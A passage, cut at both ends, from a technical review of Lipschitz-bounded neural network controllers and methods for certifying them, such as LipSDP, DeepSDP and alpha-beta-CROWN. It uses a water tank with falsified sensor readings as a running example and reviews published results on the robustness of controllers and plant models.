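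RS-LMI has a weaker guarantee than the other constrained methods because its layer bounds hold only "with high probability". The random directions also stay fixed throughout training, so the weights could adapt to them and stretch inputs more in untested directions. Splitting the joint condition into layers can also loosen the bound, contrary to the paper's claim that the bound stays the same. For the |x| network, the joint condition proves a bound of 1, but the product of the layer bounds is 2. Neither problem is serious for a network of controller size, because engineers can calculate the exact layer norms in moments once training ends. Nobody has yet tried the method on a controller, and ul Abdeen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

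| Method | Bound guaranteed for every reading? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | no | acts only where there are training data |
| Spectral normalisation | yes, with accurate singular values | wastes much of the permitted slope |
| Norm-one layers with GroupSort | yes, after an accurate final correction | still bounds each layer separately |
| Direct parameterisation | yes, by construction | extra matrix calculations in training |
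| RS-LMI | only with high probability | needs an exact check afterwards |

A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound needs only one ordinary evaluation in operation, with no additional algorithm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, lists this among their main advantages. This suits a controller that has to act within a fixed cycle time.

Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a mistake in a published program that uses Lipschitz bounds to certify a classifier's outputs, which made it approve some outputs that were not robust at all. An assessor should therefore use separate code to recompute the bound from the delivered weights.

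### Large errors and many small ones

A Lipschitz bound limits the action only if something outside the network limits the error in the readings. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) states the same condition. With a bound of 1, a level reading that is wrong by 100 mm can move the tank's inflow across its full range of 5 litres per second. For a 300 mm error the formula gives 15 litres per second, three times what the valve can deliver, so the bound rules out no inflow the valve can produce. An attacker who raises the error slowly enough can reach 300 mm in 100 minutes without setting off the cumulative-sum test.

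Many small errors can together have the same effect as one large one. Suppose the network reads 25 sensors and each reading is wrong by 0.2 units, which is 20 mm for a level sensor. The combined Euclidean size of the errors is √(25 × 0.2²) = 1 unit, so the inflow can move by 5 litres per second, as it can when one sensor is wrong by 1 unit. To keep the effect to 1 litre per second, the engineer would have to lower the Lipschitz bound to 0.2.

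Engineers can instead measure the size of the error by the largest error in any single reading. Anil and colleagues also train networks with a bound of this kind. If the bound is 1 and no reading is off by more than 0.2 units, the inflow changes by at most 1 litre per second, however many sensors the attacker controls. The network has to be less responsive, because its slopes with respect to all 25 readings can add up to no more than 1.

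Either kind of bound covers only one decision. If the level reading stays 20 mm too low, the controller still raises the true level to 820 mm, whatever the network's slope. Whether the level remains safe over time depends on the plant and the controller together.

### A constrained model of a reactor

*Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (Tan and Wu, 2023) tests norm-one layers with GroupSort on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor converts one substance to another and releases heat, and its intended operating point is unstable. The network is the plant model inside a model predictive controller, and it predicts the reactor's state 3.6 seconds ahead from the concentration, the temperature and the two control inputs.

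The experiments compared the constrained networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same size, using training data with added random noise. Each network had two hidden layers of 640 or 1,280 neurons. The errors are mean squared errors on test data, in rescaled units.

| Neurons per layer | Noise | Error, ordinary | Error, constrained | Lipschitz constant, ordinary | Lipschitz bound, constrained |
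|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.1 | 0.0046 | 0.000036 | 245 | 1.12 |
| 1,280 | 0.1 | 0.0069 | 0.000039 | 268 | 1.12 |
| 640 | 0.2 | 0.0169 | 0.000021 | 251 | 1.11 |
| 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.0310 | 0.000014 | 929 | 1.11 |

The ordinary networks had learned the noise. In a simulated run with the ordinary 640-neuron model, the control actions swung widely and the reactor did not settle properly. With the constrained model, the actions were close to those of a controller that used the true equations.

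This is good evidence that a Lipschitz constraint helps when training data are noisy, at least for networks this large. Tan and Wu did not compare it with other standard remedies for noise, such as weight penalties. They also calculated the bound of about 1.1 after training rather than fixing it in advance. Their cap of 1 on each weight in the last layer would, on its own, have allowed a bound of about 36 in the smaller network.

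The noise was only in the training data, so the results do not show protection against false readings during operation. The constraint also applies only to the predictions, and a slight change in them can make the controller choose a quite different sequence of actions. Proving a limit on the valve's response would therefore also require a bound on how much the chosen actions can change with the predictions.

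### Constrained controllers under attack

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, constrained the controller itself and attacked its inputs while it ran. One task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The attacker knew the network and the simulator and could add a limited error to the measured state. Without interference, an ordinary network and a sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned similar average rewards, −153 and −157. Under a small attack, the ordinary network could not keep the pendulum upright, while the constrained one held it with slight oscillations. Only the ordinary network failed when the readings were delayed by 0.1 seconds.

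The other task was the video game Pong, in which the network sees the screen and moves a paddle. A perfect score is 21. Here the attacker knew the network and altered the image to change its output as much as possible at each moment. The last column gives the Euclidean size of the smallest alteration that made the network lose on average.

| Network | Bound | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
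|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | lost without attack |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| All singular values 1 | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The sandwich network with a bound of 10 withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network could, and its score was less than a point lower. The network trained with spectral normalisation at the same bound never learned to play. Its steepest measured slope was only 2.8, little more than a quarter of what the bound allowed.

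These attacks resemble a falsified sensor more closely than Tan and Wu's training noise does, though neither task is an industrial process. The Pong attacker also aimed to change the network's output, not to win the game, so an attacker who planned ahead might succeed with smaller alterations than those in the table. The proved bound would still hold against such an attacker.

### A constrained controller for a reactor

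The study closest to a process plant, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, October 2026), trained a network to imitate a predictive controller for a simulated reactor with four measured concentrations. The network sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed. Its Lipschitz bound was 3.5, which the training program enforced by pulling the weights back whenever they exceeded it.

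Their proof extends the reasoning behind the 15 tests on the tank to four readings. They designed the original controller to tolerate an error of 0.05 mol/L in the feed, a tenth of its range, and allowed the network an error of 0.01 at the training points. The original controller's action changes by at most about 3.15 units for each unit of distance between two states, and the network's by at most 3.5, so the gap between them grows by at most 6.65 per unit. The error therefore stays within 0.05 at any state within 0.04 / 6.65 = 0.006 mol/L of a training point. Covering the reactor's operating region this densely took 6.4 million points. Because there are four readings, halving the distance would take about 16 times as many.

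In 100 simulated runs the network's largest error was 0.0009 mol/L, and the reactor never left its permitted limits. The network needed 0.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 for the original controller.

The guarantee implied by "certified" in the title depends on two conditions. First, the true maximum steepness must not exceed 3.15, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated that figure from 10,000 sampled states and may have missed a steeper spot. Second, each state must have a nearby training point, and the original controller's rule must vary smoothly between the two. They acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

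They did not falsify any readings either. But under their bound, falsifying one reading by 0.01 mol/L can move the feed by at most 0.035 mol/L, or 7 per cent of its range. An error of 0.14 mol/L, about a third of the permitted range of each concentration, could move the feed from one end of its range to the other.

### What the constraint costs

A constrained network may perform worse because the task needs a steeper slope than the constraint allows. No layer design can avoid this loss of performance. The tank example illustrates the size of the loss for a network that reads only the level, outputs a flow request of 2 litres per second at 800 mm and uses the full slope allowed.

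| Bound | Slope (L/s per mm) | Most that a 20 mm error moves the inflow | Level if demand rises to 3 L/s | Time to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 L/s | 700 mm | 2 min 15 s |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 L/s | 780 mm | 24 s |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 L/s | 790 mm | 10 s |

If the network also reads the outlet meter, it can follow changes in demand without letting the level drop, but the two inputs have to share the Lipschitz bound. Matching the inflow to the metered outflow takes a slope of 1, since 5 litres per second counts as one unit for both. That uses up a bound of 1 entirely, while a bound of 1.25 leaves a slope of 0.75 for the level, because 1² + 0.75² = 1.25². With a slope of 1 on the meter, the network would also follow a false reading litre for litre.

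A network may also perform poorly because the method used to constrain it keeps its slope below the permitted bound, but this loss of accuracy is largely avoidable. Wang and Manchester compared networks with 48 million parameters each on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. The sandwich network classified 57.5 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 31.6 per cent for the network that used the less computationally demanding approximation to norm-preserving matrices. With a suitable bound, most of the constrained designs they tested were more accurate than an unconstrained network even on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell when the bound was too small.

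The claim that well-designed constrained networks lose little performance is convincing as long as the bound allows the slope that the task needs. Holding a pendulum upright takes sharp corrections, and Barbara and colleagues found that performance suffered when they lowered the bound from 4 to 3. Many tanks and columns change slowly, so a controller with a gentle slope can probably handle them, but it may not be able to handle a reactor that heats itself.

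Before training, engineers can estimate the slope the network will need. Alsmeier and colleagues measured how steeply their existing controller responded and set the network's bound about 11 per cent higher. This method doesn't work with the tank's old on/off controller, which jumps between closed and fully open and so has no finite slope. Engineers can instead work backwards from the level drop and recovery time that customers will accept.

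The choice of input units can also divide the sensitivity unevenly between sensors. If 200 mm counts as one unit for a level sensor that an attacker could easily reach, a bound of 1 allows a response of only 0.025 litres per second per millimetre for that sensor. A better-protected sensor can keep its 100 mm unit, which allows 0.05.

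## Computing Lipschitz bounds and checking outputs with semidefinite programming

Someone has to calculate a Lipschitz bound from the finished weights if the vendor trained the controller in the ordinary way, without a built-in bound, or if an assessor wants to confirm the bound it came with.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

At any reading, each ReLU neuron is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a straight-line function whose slope follows directly from the weights. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among all the patterns that some reading can produce. Twenty neurons have about a million possible patterns, and 64 have about 18 billion billion. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard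 even with a single hidden layer, so no known method is fast on every large network.

The difficulty comes from having many inputs. If the tank's network reads only the level and has one hidden layer of 64 neurons, each neuron switches at most once as the level rises, so the output has at most 65 straight segments. A program can list their slopes quickly. For networks with up to about five inputs, Scaman and Virmaux recommend a grid search as a baseline, but a grid can miss a steep spot between its points. A controller that reads 25 sensors needs a different approach.

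The product of the layers' norms usually overestimates the Lipschitz constant, because the output that one layer stretches most rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the activations in between can do little to align the two. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised network in which every matrix has a single dominant direction, chosen at random. Each layer of activations then makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices and four layers of activations, the product is about 97 times too large. For the tank, a true constant of 0.05 litres per second per millimetre would be estimated as 4.9, and an error of little more than 1 mm could seem to move the valve across its whole range. Directions in a trained network are not random, so the overestimate is normally smaller.

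### The LipSDP condition

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get a tighter bound by considering all the neurons together. Their method, LipSDP, is easiest to follow for one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₁ φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁

Here φ applies the activation function to each neuron. If any two inputs to the network differ by a, the inputs to the neurons differ by v = W₀a. If the neurons' outputs differ by d, the network's outputs differ by W₁d. The constants b₀ and b₁ cancel.

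The exact value of d depends on where the two inputs lie. LipSDP ignores that and uses only the fact that the slope of the activation function is between 0 and 1, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. A neuron's output therefore moves in the same direction as its input and no further. In other words, dᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, which is equivalent to

dᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiplying each of these inequalities by 2λᵢ, where the multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive, and adding them up gives

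2 Σ λᵢdᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ) ≥ 0.

The aim is to prove that ‖W₁d‖² ≤ ρ‖a‖², since √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. It is enough to show that

‖W₁d‖² − ρ‖a‖² + 2 Σ λᵢdᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ 0

for every a and d. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the first two terms together cannot be positive.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in a and d. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the matrix of this expression is

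```
M = [ −ρI      W₀ᵀT        ]
    [ TW₀      W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T  ]
```

The expression is never positive exactly when M has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ for which this holds is a semidefinite programme, because ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, so a standard solver can find the best values. For a deeper network, the same argument gives a larger matrix that covers the neurons of every layer.

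### Two small networks worked by hand

The network for |x|, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has W₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ, W₁ = (1, 1) and a norm product of 2. With both multipliers equal to 1, the LipSDP matrix is

```
M = [ −ρ    1   −1 ]
    [  1   −1    1 ]
    [ −1    1   −1 ]
```

For ρ = 1, the quadratic expression is −(a − d₁ + d₂)², which is never positive, and the eigenvalues of −M are 3, 0 and 0. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of √1 = 1, the true constant. No smaller ρ can pass, because moving the input from 0 to 1 gives a = 1, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0. The expression then equals 1 − ρ, which is positive for any ρ below 1.

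With the tank's scaling, the norm product bounds the change in inflow caused by a 20 mm error at 2 litres per second. For the same network, LipSDP gives a tighter bound of 1 litre per second.

LipSDP does less well if the second sign changes. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1, but LipSDP's best bound is 2, no better than the norm product. The inequalities allow both neurons to have a slope of 1 at once, although one of them is always off. For a = 1, they permit d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1, which would change the output by 2.

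Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds for image classifiers were tighter than those of two earlier methods and almost equal to the true constants. They estimated the true constants with a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For the network above, that norm is 2 and the true constant is 1, so it is not always a lower bound. This does not affect the comparison with earlier methods, but it makes the closeness to the true constants less certain. Evaluating the network at two inputs and dividing the change in output by the change in input gives a dependable lower bound.

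### A published certificate that was wrong

LipSDP came in three variants. The derivation above is LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that LipSDP-Network's bounds can be false.

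The extra multipliers rely on all the neurons having the same activation function. At a single input, two neurons are two points on the same curve, and the line between them has a slope between 0 and 1. LipSDP-Network applies this to the changes between two inputs:

(d₁ − d₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (d₁ − d₂)) ≥ 0

That inequality can fail. Suppose the input to one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0, and the input to another rises from 0 to 1. Then v₁ = 1.5, v₂ = 1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, and the left-hand side is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. (Pauli and colleagues use twice this expression and print its value as −2. It should be −3, but their argument needs only the minus sign.)

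The consequences can be severe. Their example is a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

The network's steepest slope is about 0.93. If only the pair's multiplier is used, the input weights cancel out of the matrix, and the condition holds for every positive ρ. LipSDP-Network could therefore certify a bound of 0.001. With the tank's scaling, an assessor would conclude that a 20 mm error changes the inflow by at most 0.001 litres per second, when the error could change the inflow by about 0.93 litres per second. LipSDP-Neuron gives a correct bound of 1 for the same network, again with both multipliers equal to 1.

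Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with one multiplier per neuron and no pairs, and ul Abdeen and colleagues use that version for the same reason. But the error is easy to miss. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published LipSDP in 2019, called the paper's claims "theoretically justified", and Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues' code page describes LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant.

Recomputing the bound with separate code would not have exposed this error, because the mathematics was wrong and even a correct second implementation would have given the same false bound. Separate code guards against programming mistakes, such as the one Tobler and colleagues found in a published certifier, but an assessor should also ask which theorem a certificate relies on and whether anyone has since corrected it.

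Searching for a counterexample is a further check that takes little computation. In the cosine network, moving the input from −1.5 to −0.5 changes the output by 0.84, which disproves a bound of 0.001. Such a search cannot confirm a bound, and it may miss one that is only slightly too low.

### Bounding the output over a box of readings

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output changes, but engineers often need to know how high the output can go. For the tank, they might ask whether the network's output ever exceeds 2 litres per second when the reading is between 820 and 1,100 mm. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) answer such questions with a related method called DeepSDP in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. One successful DeepSDP proof could replace the 15 tests on the tank's network without needing a Lipschitz bound.

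DeepSDP also works by adding up inequalities. The range of readings becomes

(x − 820)(1,100 − x) ≥ 0,

which is true exactly when x is between 820 and 1,100. With several readings there is one such inequality for each, and together they describe a box. A ReLU neuron with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, which together define the ReLU exactly. The solver gives each condition a multiplier and looks for the smallest number D for which the weighted sum proves that the output never exceeds D.

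If D is 2 or less, the limit holds throughout the box. If D is 2.3, the network may break the limit, or the proof may be too loose to show that the limit holds.

The check can include the limits of the valve. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas represent a clamp on the output as two extra ReLU layers. For a valve that delivers between 0 and 5 litres per second, the clamped command is

5 − ReLU(5 − ReLU(u)),

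where u is the network's request. They used such a clamp on a small controller with two inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, which they had trained to imitate model predictive control.

DeepSDP can safely use inequalities for pairs of neurons because it compares the neurons at the same input. In the experiments, pairs within a layer made no difference, but pairs across layers tightened the bounds for deeper networks.

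The table shows average results for 100 random ReLU networks of each depth, with ten inputs that could each vary by 0.2 in either direction. The exact method is mixed-integer programming, which searches through the on and off patterns. The linear method is a simpler relaxation that takes negligible time.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP bound | Linear bound | Time, exact | Time, DeepSDP |
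|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.04 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 26 s | 8 s |
| 3 | no result | 11.08 | 50.60 | no result | 34 s |
| 4 | no result | 47.74 | 368.65 | no result | 79 s |
| 5 | no result | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | no result | 165 s |

With one hidden layer, the DeepSDP bound was about 5 per cent too high and the exact method was faster, so there was no reason to accept an approximation. With two hidden layers, the bound was about 24 per cent too high. How far off it is for deeper networks is unknown, because there is no exact answer to compare it with. The tested networks had random weights, and a trained controller may behave differently.

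### Local and global bounds

Restricting the readings to a box fixes the slopes of many neurons. A quick first pass through the network calculates the range of each neuron's input. If the range is entirely positive, the neuron is always on and its slope is exactly 1, and if the range is entirely negative, the slope is exactly 0. Only the remaining neurons need to be allowed any slope from 0 to 1.

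The same information can tighten a Lipschitz bound. A global bound covers every input, while a local one covers only the inputs in a given region. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the best global LipSDP bound is 2. If the region contains only positive inputs, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the local bound is 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates local bounds for deep networks in this way.

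A local bound applies only if the true reading and the false one are both inside the region. If engineers calculate it for levels between 700 and 900 mm, the guarantee does not cover a false reading of 650 mm. Clipping every reading to the region before it reaches the network fixes this. Clipping never increases the distance between two readings, so the local bound then holds for any reading. However, the network can no longer distinguish 900 mm from 1,050 mm, which would be dangerous in this tank. A region from 0 to 1,100 mm avoids the problem but gives a looser bound.

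### Running times

Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the layer from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied the time by about nine, which is roughly the cubic growth that ul Abdeen and colleagues describe.

They also obtained a bound for a network of 50,000 neurons, in 500 layers of 100, in about 12 minutes by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. This multiplication brings back some of the looseness of the norm product, so the result does not show how LipSDP performs on an unsplit network.

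The original method can easily handle a controller with 48 neurons, like the one that imitates predictive control. Faster methods are useful for larger networks and for checks that engineers repeat many times, such as during training.

### Splitting the problem by layers

Each layer of an ordinary network feeds only the next one, so most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero. Methods based on chordal sparsity use this pattern to replace the condition on one large matrix with conditions on several smaller, overlapping ones.

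In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) prove that the large condition holds exactly when a sequence of smaller ones does, each no larger than a single layer's weight matrix. The method fixes the multipliers one layer at a time, based only on that layer and the next, so it may miss the combination that gives the best overall bound. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, calculates a single multiplier for each layer from a formula and needs no semidefinite programming.

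For the |x| network, ECLipsE gives the true value of 1, to within the solver's accuracy. ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 (about 1.41) because its formula does not use the next layer's weights, but this is still tighter than the norm product of 2.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times for deeper networks, with bounds very close to those of existing methods and sometimes better. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with the number of layers and that the fast version typically gives looser bounds. An engineer can run the fast version first, and the slower one only if the first bound is too high to be useful.

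These methods need an activation function that acts on each number separately, so an assessor cannot apply them unchanged to a network that uses GroupSort. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends one such method, LipSDP, to activation functions that are not slope-restricted.

### Bound propagation and branching

The program alpha-beta-CROWN checks outputs differently, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It bounds each activation function with one straight line above and one below, over the neuron's possible input range. Combining straight-line functions gives another straight-line function, so the program can carry these limits through the whole network quickly. The result is a straight-line function that is never above the true output,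 and its lowest value over the box is at a corner.

The bound depends on the choice of lines. If a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, a valid lower line for ReLU(x) is s × x, where s is any slope from 0 to 1. For ReLU(−x), it is −t × x, with t in the same range. Adding the two lines gives (s − t) × x. If s and t are equal, this proves that the output is at least 0, which is the true minimum. With s = 1 and t = 0, it proves only that the output is at least −1. Verifiers of this kind therefore adjust the slopes to get the best bound.

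If the bound is still inconclusive, the program splits the box in two and tries again on each half. Fewer neurons can switch within a smaller box, so the lines fit more closely. Splitting can also tighten Lipschitz bounds. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), splitting the inputs at zero gives a slope of exactly 1 on each half, which lowers the bound from 2 to 1.

Li and colleagues say that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once, whereas semidefinite methods make poor use of such hardware. Their program can also check the controller together with the plant's equations. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In a safety case, "unknown" must count as unproven, even if the program has only run out of time.

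The number of boxes can grow exponentially. Halving the range of each of 25 readings once gives more than 33 million boxes. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by trimming parts of a box that the program has already verified or that cannot matter. In some tests this removed 96 per cent of the subproblems. The method is part of the version of alpha-beta-CROWN that won the 2025 international competition for neural network verifiers.

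### Combining the two approaches

Bound propagation works best when each reading has its own error limit, so that the possible readings form a box. It works poorly when the limit is on the combined Euclidean size of the errors, because the smallest box containing all the possible readings also allows larger combined errors. For example, if 25 readings may have a combined error of at most 1 unit, the box lets every reading be wrong by 1 unit at the same time, which is a combined error of 5 units. With n readings, the box allows a combined error of up to √n times the limit.

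*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses semidefinite programming to derive linear bounds that fit the Euclidean limit directly. It adds only one parameter per layer, whereas in an ordinary semidefinite method the number of parameters grows with the square of the layer's size. Chiu and colleagues say ordinary semidefinite methods are too slow for networks of more than about 10,000 neurons.

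SDP-CROWN was tested on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The results are the percentages of test images for which each method proved that no permitted change to the image would make a correct classification wrong.

| Method | Images verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading bound-propagation methods | 2.5–6.0% | up to 289 s |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | negligible |
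| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

The simplest method beat three more sophisticated ones because those three replaced the Euclidean error limit with a box. In a process plant, each instrument usually has its own error limit, and together these limits do form a box, so SDP-CROWN would offer little advantage there. For a controller with a few hundred neurons, LipSDP-Neuron can compute a global Lipschitz bound within seconds, and alpha-beta-CROWN can check particular limits on the valve. Network size rarely prevents a proof at this scale.

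### What a certificate leaves out

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but solvers and controllers round their numbers. In the |x| example, two eigenvalues of −M are exactly zero, so even a tiny rounding error could make one of them negative and invalidate the proof. Accepting a slightly higher bound avoids this problem. With both multipliers at 1.01 and ρ at 1.02, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.007, which leaves room for rounding, and the bound rises only from 1 to 1.01. A separate program can then check the eigenvalues using arithmetic that tracks rounding errors.

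Engineers need to allow separately for the controller's rounding. If they store the weights at lower precision to fit a small industrial computer, the result is a different network, which they need to certify. Rounding the output adds a further error. If the valve command moves in steps of 0.1 litres per second, two almost identical readings can produce commands a whole step apart, however low the Lipschitz bound. A limit of 1 litre per second on the change in command caused by a 20 mm error therefore becomes 1.1 litres per second.

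A certificate also covers only the calculation from the network's input onwards, and that input may not be the sensor reading. Suppose the control program gives the tank's network both the level and its change since the last reading. Each input is scaled so that 100 mm is one unit, and the network's Lipschitz bound is 1. If the attacker makes the latest reading 20 mm too low, both inputs are wrong by 20 mm. Their combined error is 28 mm, and the inflow can move by 1.4 litres per second instead of 1. If the previous reading was also 20 mm too high, the change is wrong by 40 mm and the inflow can move by 2.2 litres per second, although both readings are within the 20 mm limit. Engineers should therefore certify the whole calculation from the sensor reading to the valve command, including filters and software sensors.

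Retraining changes the weights and voids the old certificate, even if the new network performs almost identically in tests. Engineers can store a hash of the weights with the certificate to check whether the certificate belongs to the network in service. Recalculating a bound for 500 neurons takes seconds, so they can do it at every update. A controller that keeps learning while it runs needs a design that guarantees the bound for all possible weights, such as Wang and Manchester's.

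The falsification bound ε is an assumption about how far an attacker can falsify a sensor reading, and no calculation on the network can confirm it. Engineers who set ε to 20 mm should record what enforces that limit in the plant, such as a second level sensor on its own cable, and how staff would notice if that safeguard stopped working.

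## Checking that plant and controller together stay within safe limits

A tight Lipschitz limit on the network does not by itself make the tank safe. A controller that ignores its sensor has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible, and no false reading can affect it. But if it always requests 2.1 litres per second and customers draw 2, the level rises 0.5 mm every 10 seconds and the tank overflows after 100 minutes. To prove that the plant stays safe, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each action changes the level and the level determines the next reading.

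### The tank as a closed loop

Consider a linear controller that requests

inflow = 2 − g × (reading − 800),

where the gain g is 0.05 litres per second per millimetre. This is the steepest slope that a Lipschitz bound of 1 allows in the tank's scaled units. Let e be the true level minus 800 mm, and let a be the falsification, so that the reading is 800 + e + a. Putting the inflow into the tank's level equation gives

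e(t+1) = e(t) − 5g × (e(t) + a) = (1 − 5g) × e(t) − 5g × a.

For g = 0.05, this becomes e(t+1) = 0.75 e(t) − 0.25 a. The level settles when e(t+1) equals e(t), which happens at e = −a. A reading that stays 20 mm too low therefore leaves the tank 20 mm too full. The gain cancels out, so this result holds for every gain at which the level settles.

The gain does affect how fast the level moves. The table shows how much the true level rises after the reading becomes 20 mm too low.

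| Gain (L/s per mm) | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 mm | 5.3 mm | 20 mm |
| 0.05 | 5 mm | 16.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 0.1 | 10 mm | 19.7 mm | 20 mm |

A low Lipschitz bound helps if somebody discovers the false reading within a minute or so, but it makes no difference if the falsification lasts.

With true readings, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 5g. The deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so g must be above 0 and below 0.4. At higher gains, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove. In this tank, the valve's limits keep the swings from growing indefinitely. The level eventually oscillates somewhere between 790 and 815 mm, which wears out the valve but does not cause a spill. Delays lower the limit on the gain. The loop is unstable above 0.2 if each command takes effect one step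 late, and above about 0.12 if the delay is two steps.

### Why Lipschitz-only proofs are cautious

A network's response is rarely linear. Suppose its correction corresponds to a gain that can vary from 0.01 to 0.05 at each step, and the error in the reading can vary within 20 mm.

The simplest proof takes the worst value of each term in the loop equation. The factor 1 − 5g is at most 0.95, and 5g × a is at most 0.25 × 20 = 5 mm, so

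|e(t+1)| ≤ 0.95 |e(t)| + 5.

This proves that a level starting near the target stays within 100 mm of it, because 0.95 × 100 + 5 = 100. But the two worst cases cannot occur together. The factor 0.95 needs a gain of 0.01, while the 5 mm needs a gain of 0.05. Using one shared gain in both places gives

|e(t+1)| ≤ (1 − 5g) |e(t)| + 5g × 20,

which is a weighted average of the present deviation and 20 mm. It can't exceed the larger of the two. If the level starts within 20 mm of the target, it stays there, so the range from 780 to 820 mm is an invariant set: once inside, the controlled tank never leaves.

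Both proofs are correct, but they lead to different decisions. The rim is 300 mm above the target. Engineers could accept a falsification of up to 60 mm under the first proof and up to 300 mm under the second.

Knowing only the Lipschitz bound is even worse. The bound alone cannot prove that this tank is safe, because safe and dangerous controllers can both satisfy it. A bound of 0.05 permits any slope from −0.05 to 0.05, so it allows a controller that ignores the level and one that adds water as the level rises. The tank does not return to a particular level on its own, so it needs a minimum amount of correction as well as a maximum.

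The small-gain theorem, the classical way of working with maximum gains, treats the plant and the controller as two amplifiers that feed each other. If the product of their gains is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and all signals stay bounded. The theorem does not apply to the bare tank, because a constant surplus of water raises the level without limit, so the tank's gain is infinite.

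Engineers can get round this by splitting the controller into a straight line and a remainder. For the tank, they would combine a fixed gain of 0.03 with the plant, leaving a remainder with a gain of at most 0.02 in either direction. An extra 1 litre per second now moves the level by at most 33.3 mm. The product of the gains is 33.3 × 0.02 = 0.67, which is below 1, so the loop is bounded. For a reading falsified by 20 mm, the calculation gives a limit of 100 mm, the same as the cautious proof. The theorem uses the maximum size of each signal but doesn't account for the fact that one reading determines both parts of the action.

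### Lyapunov functions and quadratic constraints

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the plant a number that behaves like energy. This number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. If such a function exists, the plant returns to its target.

For the tank with true readings, V = e² works. Let w be the amount by which the controller cuts the inflow below 2 litres per second. If the gain lies between 0.01 and 0.05, then w lies between 0.01e and 0.05e, which is equivalent to the quadratic constraint

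(w − 0.01e)(0.05e − w) ≥ 0.

One step changes V by (e − 5w)² − e² = 25w² − 10ew. Multiplying the constraint by 500/3 and adding it gives

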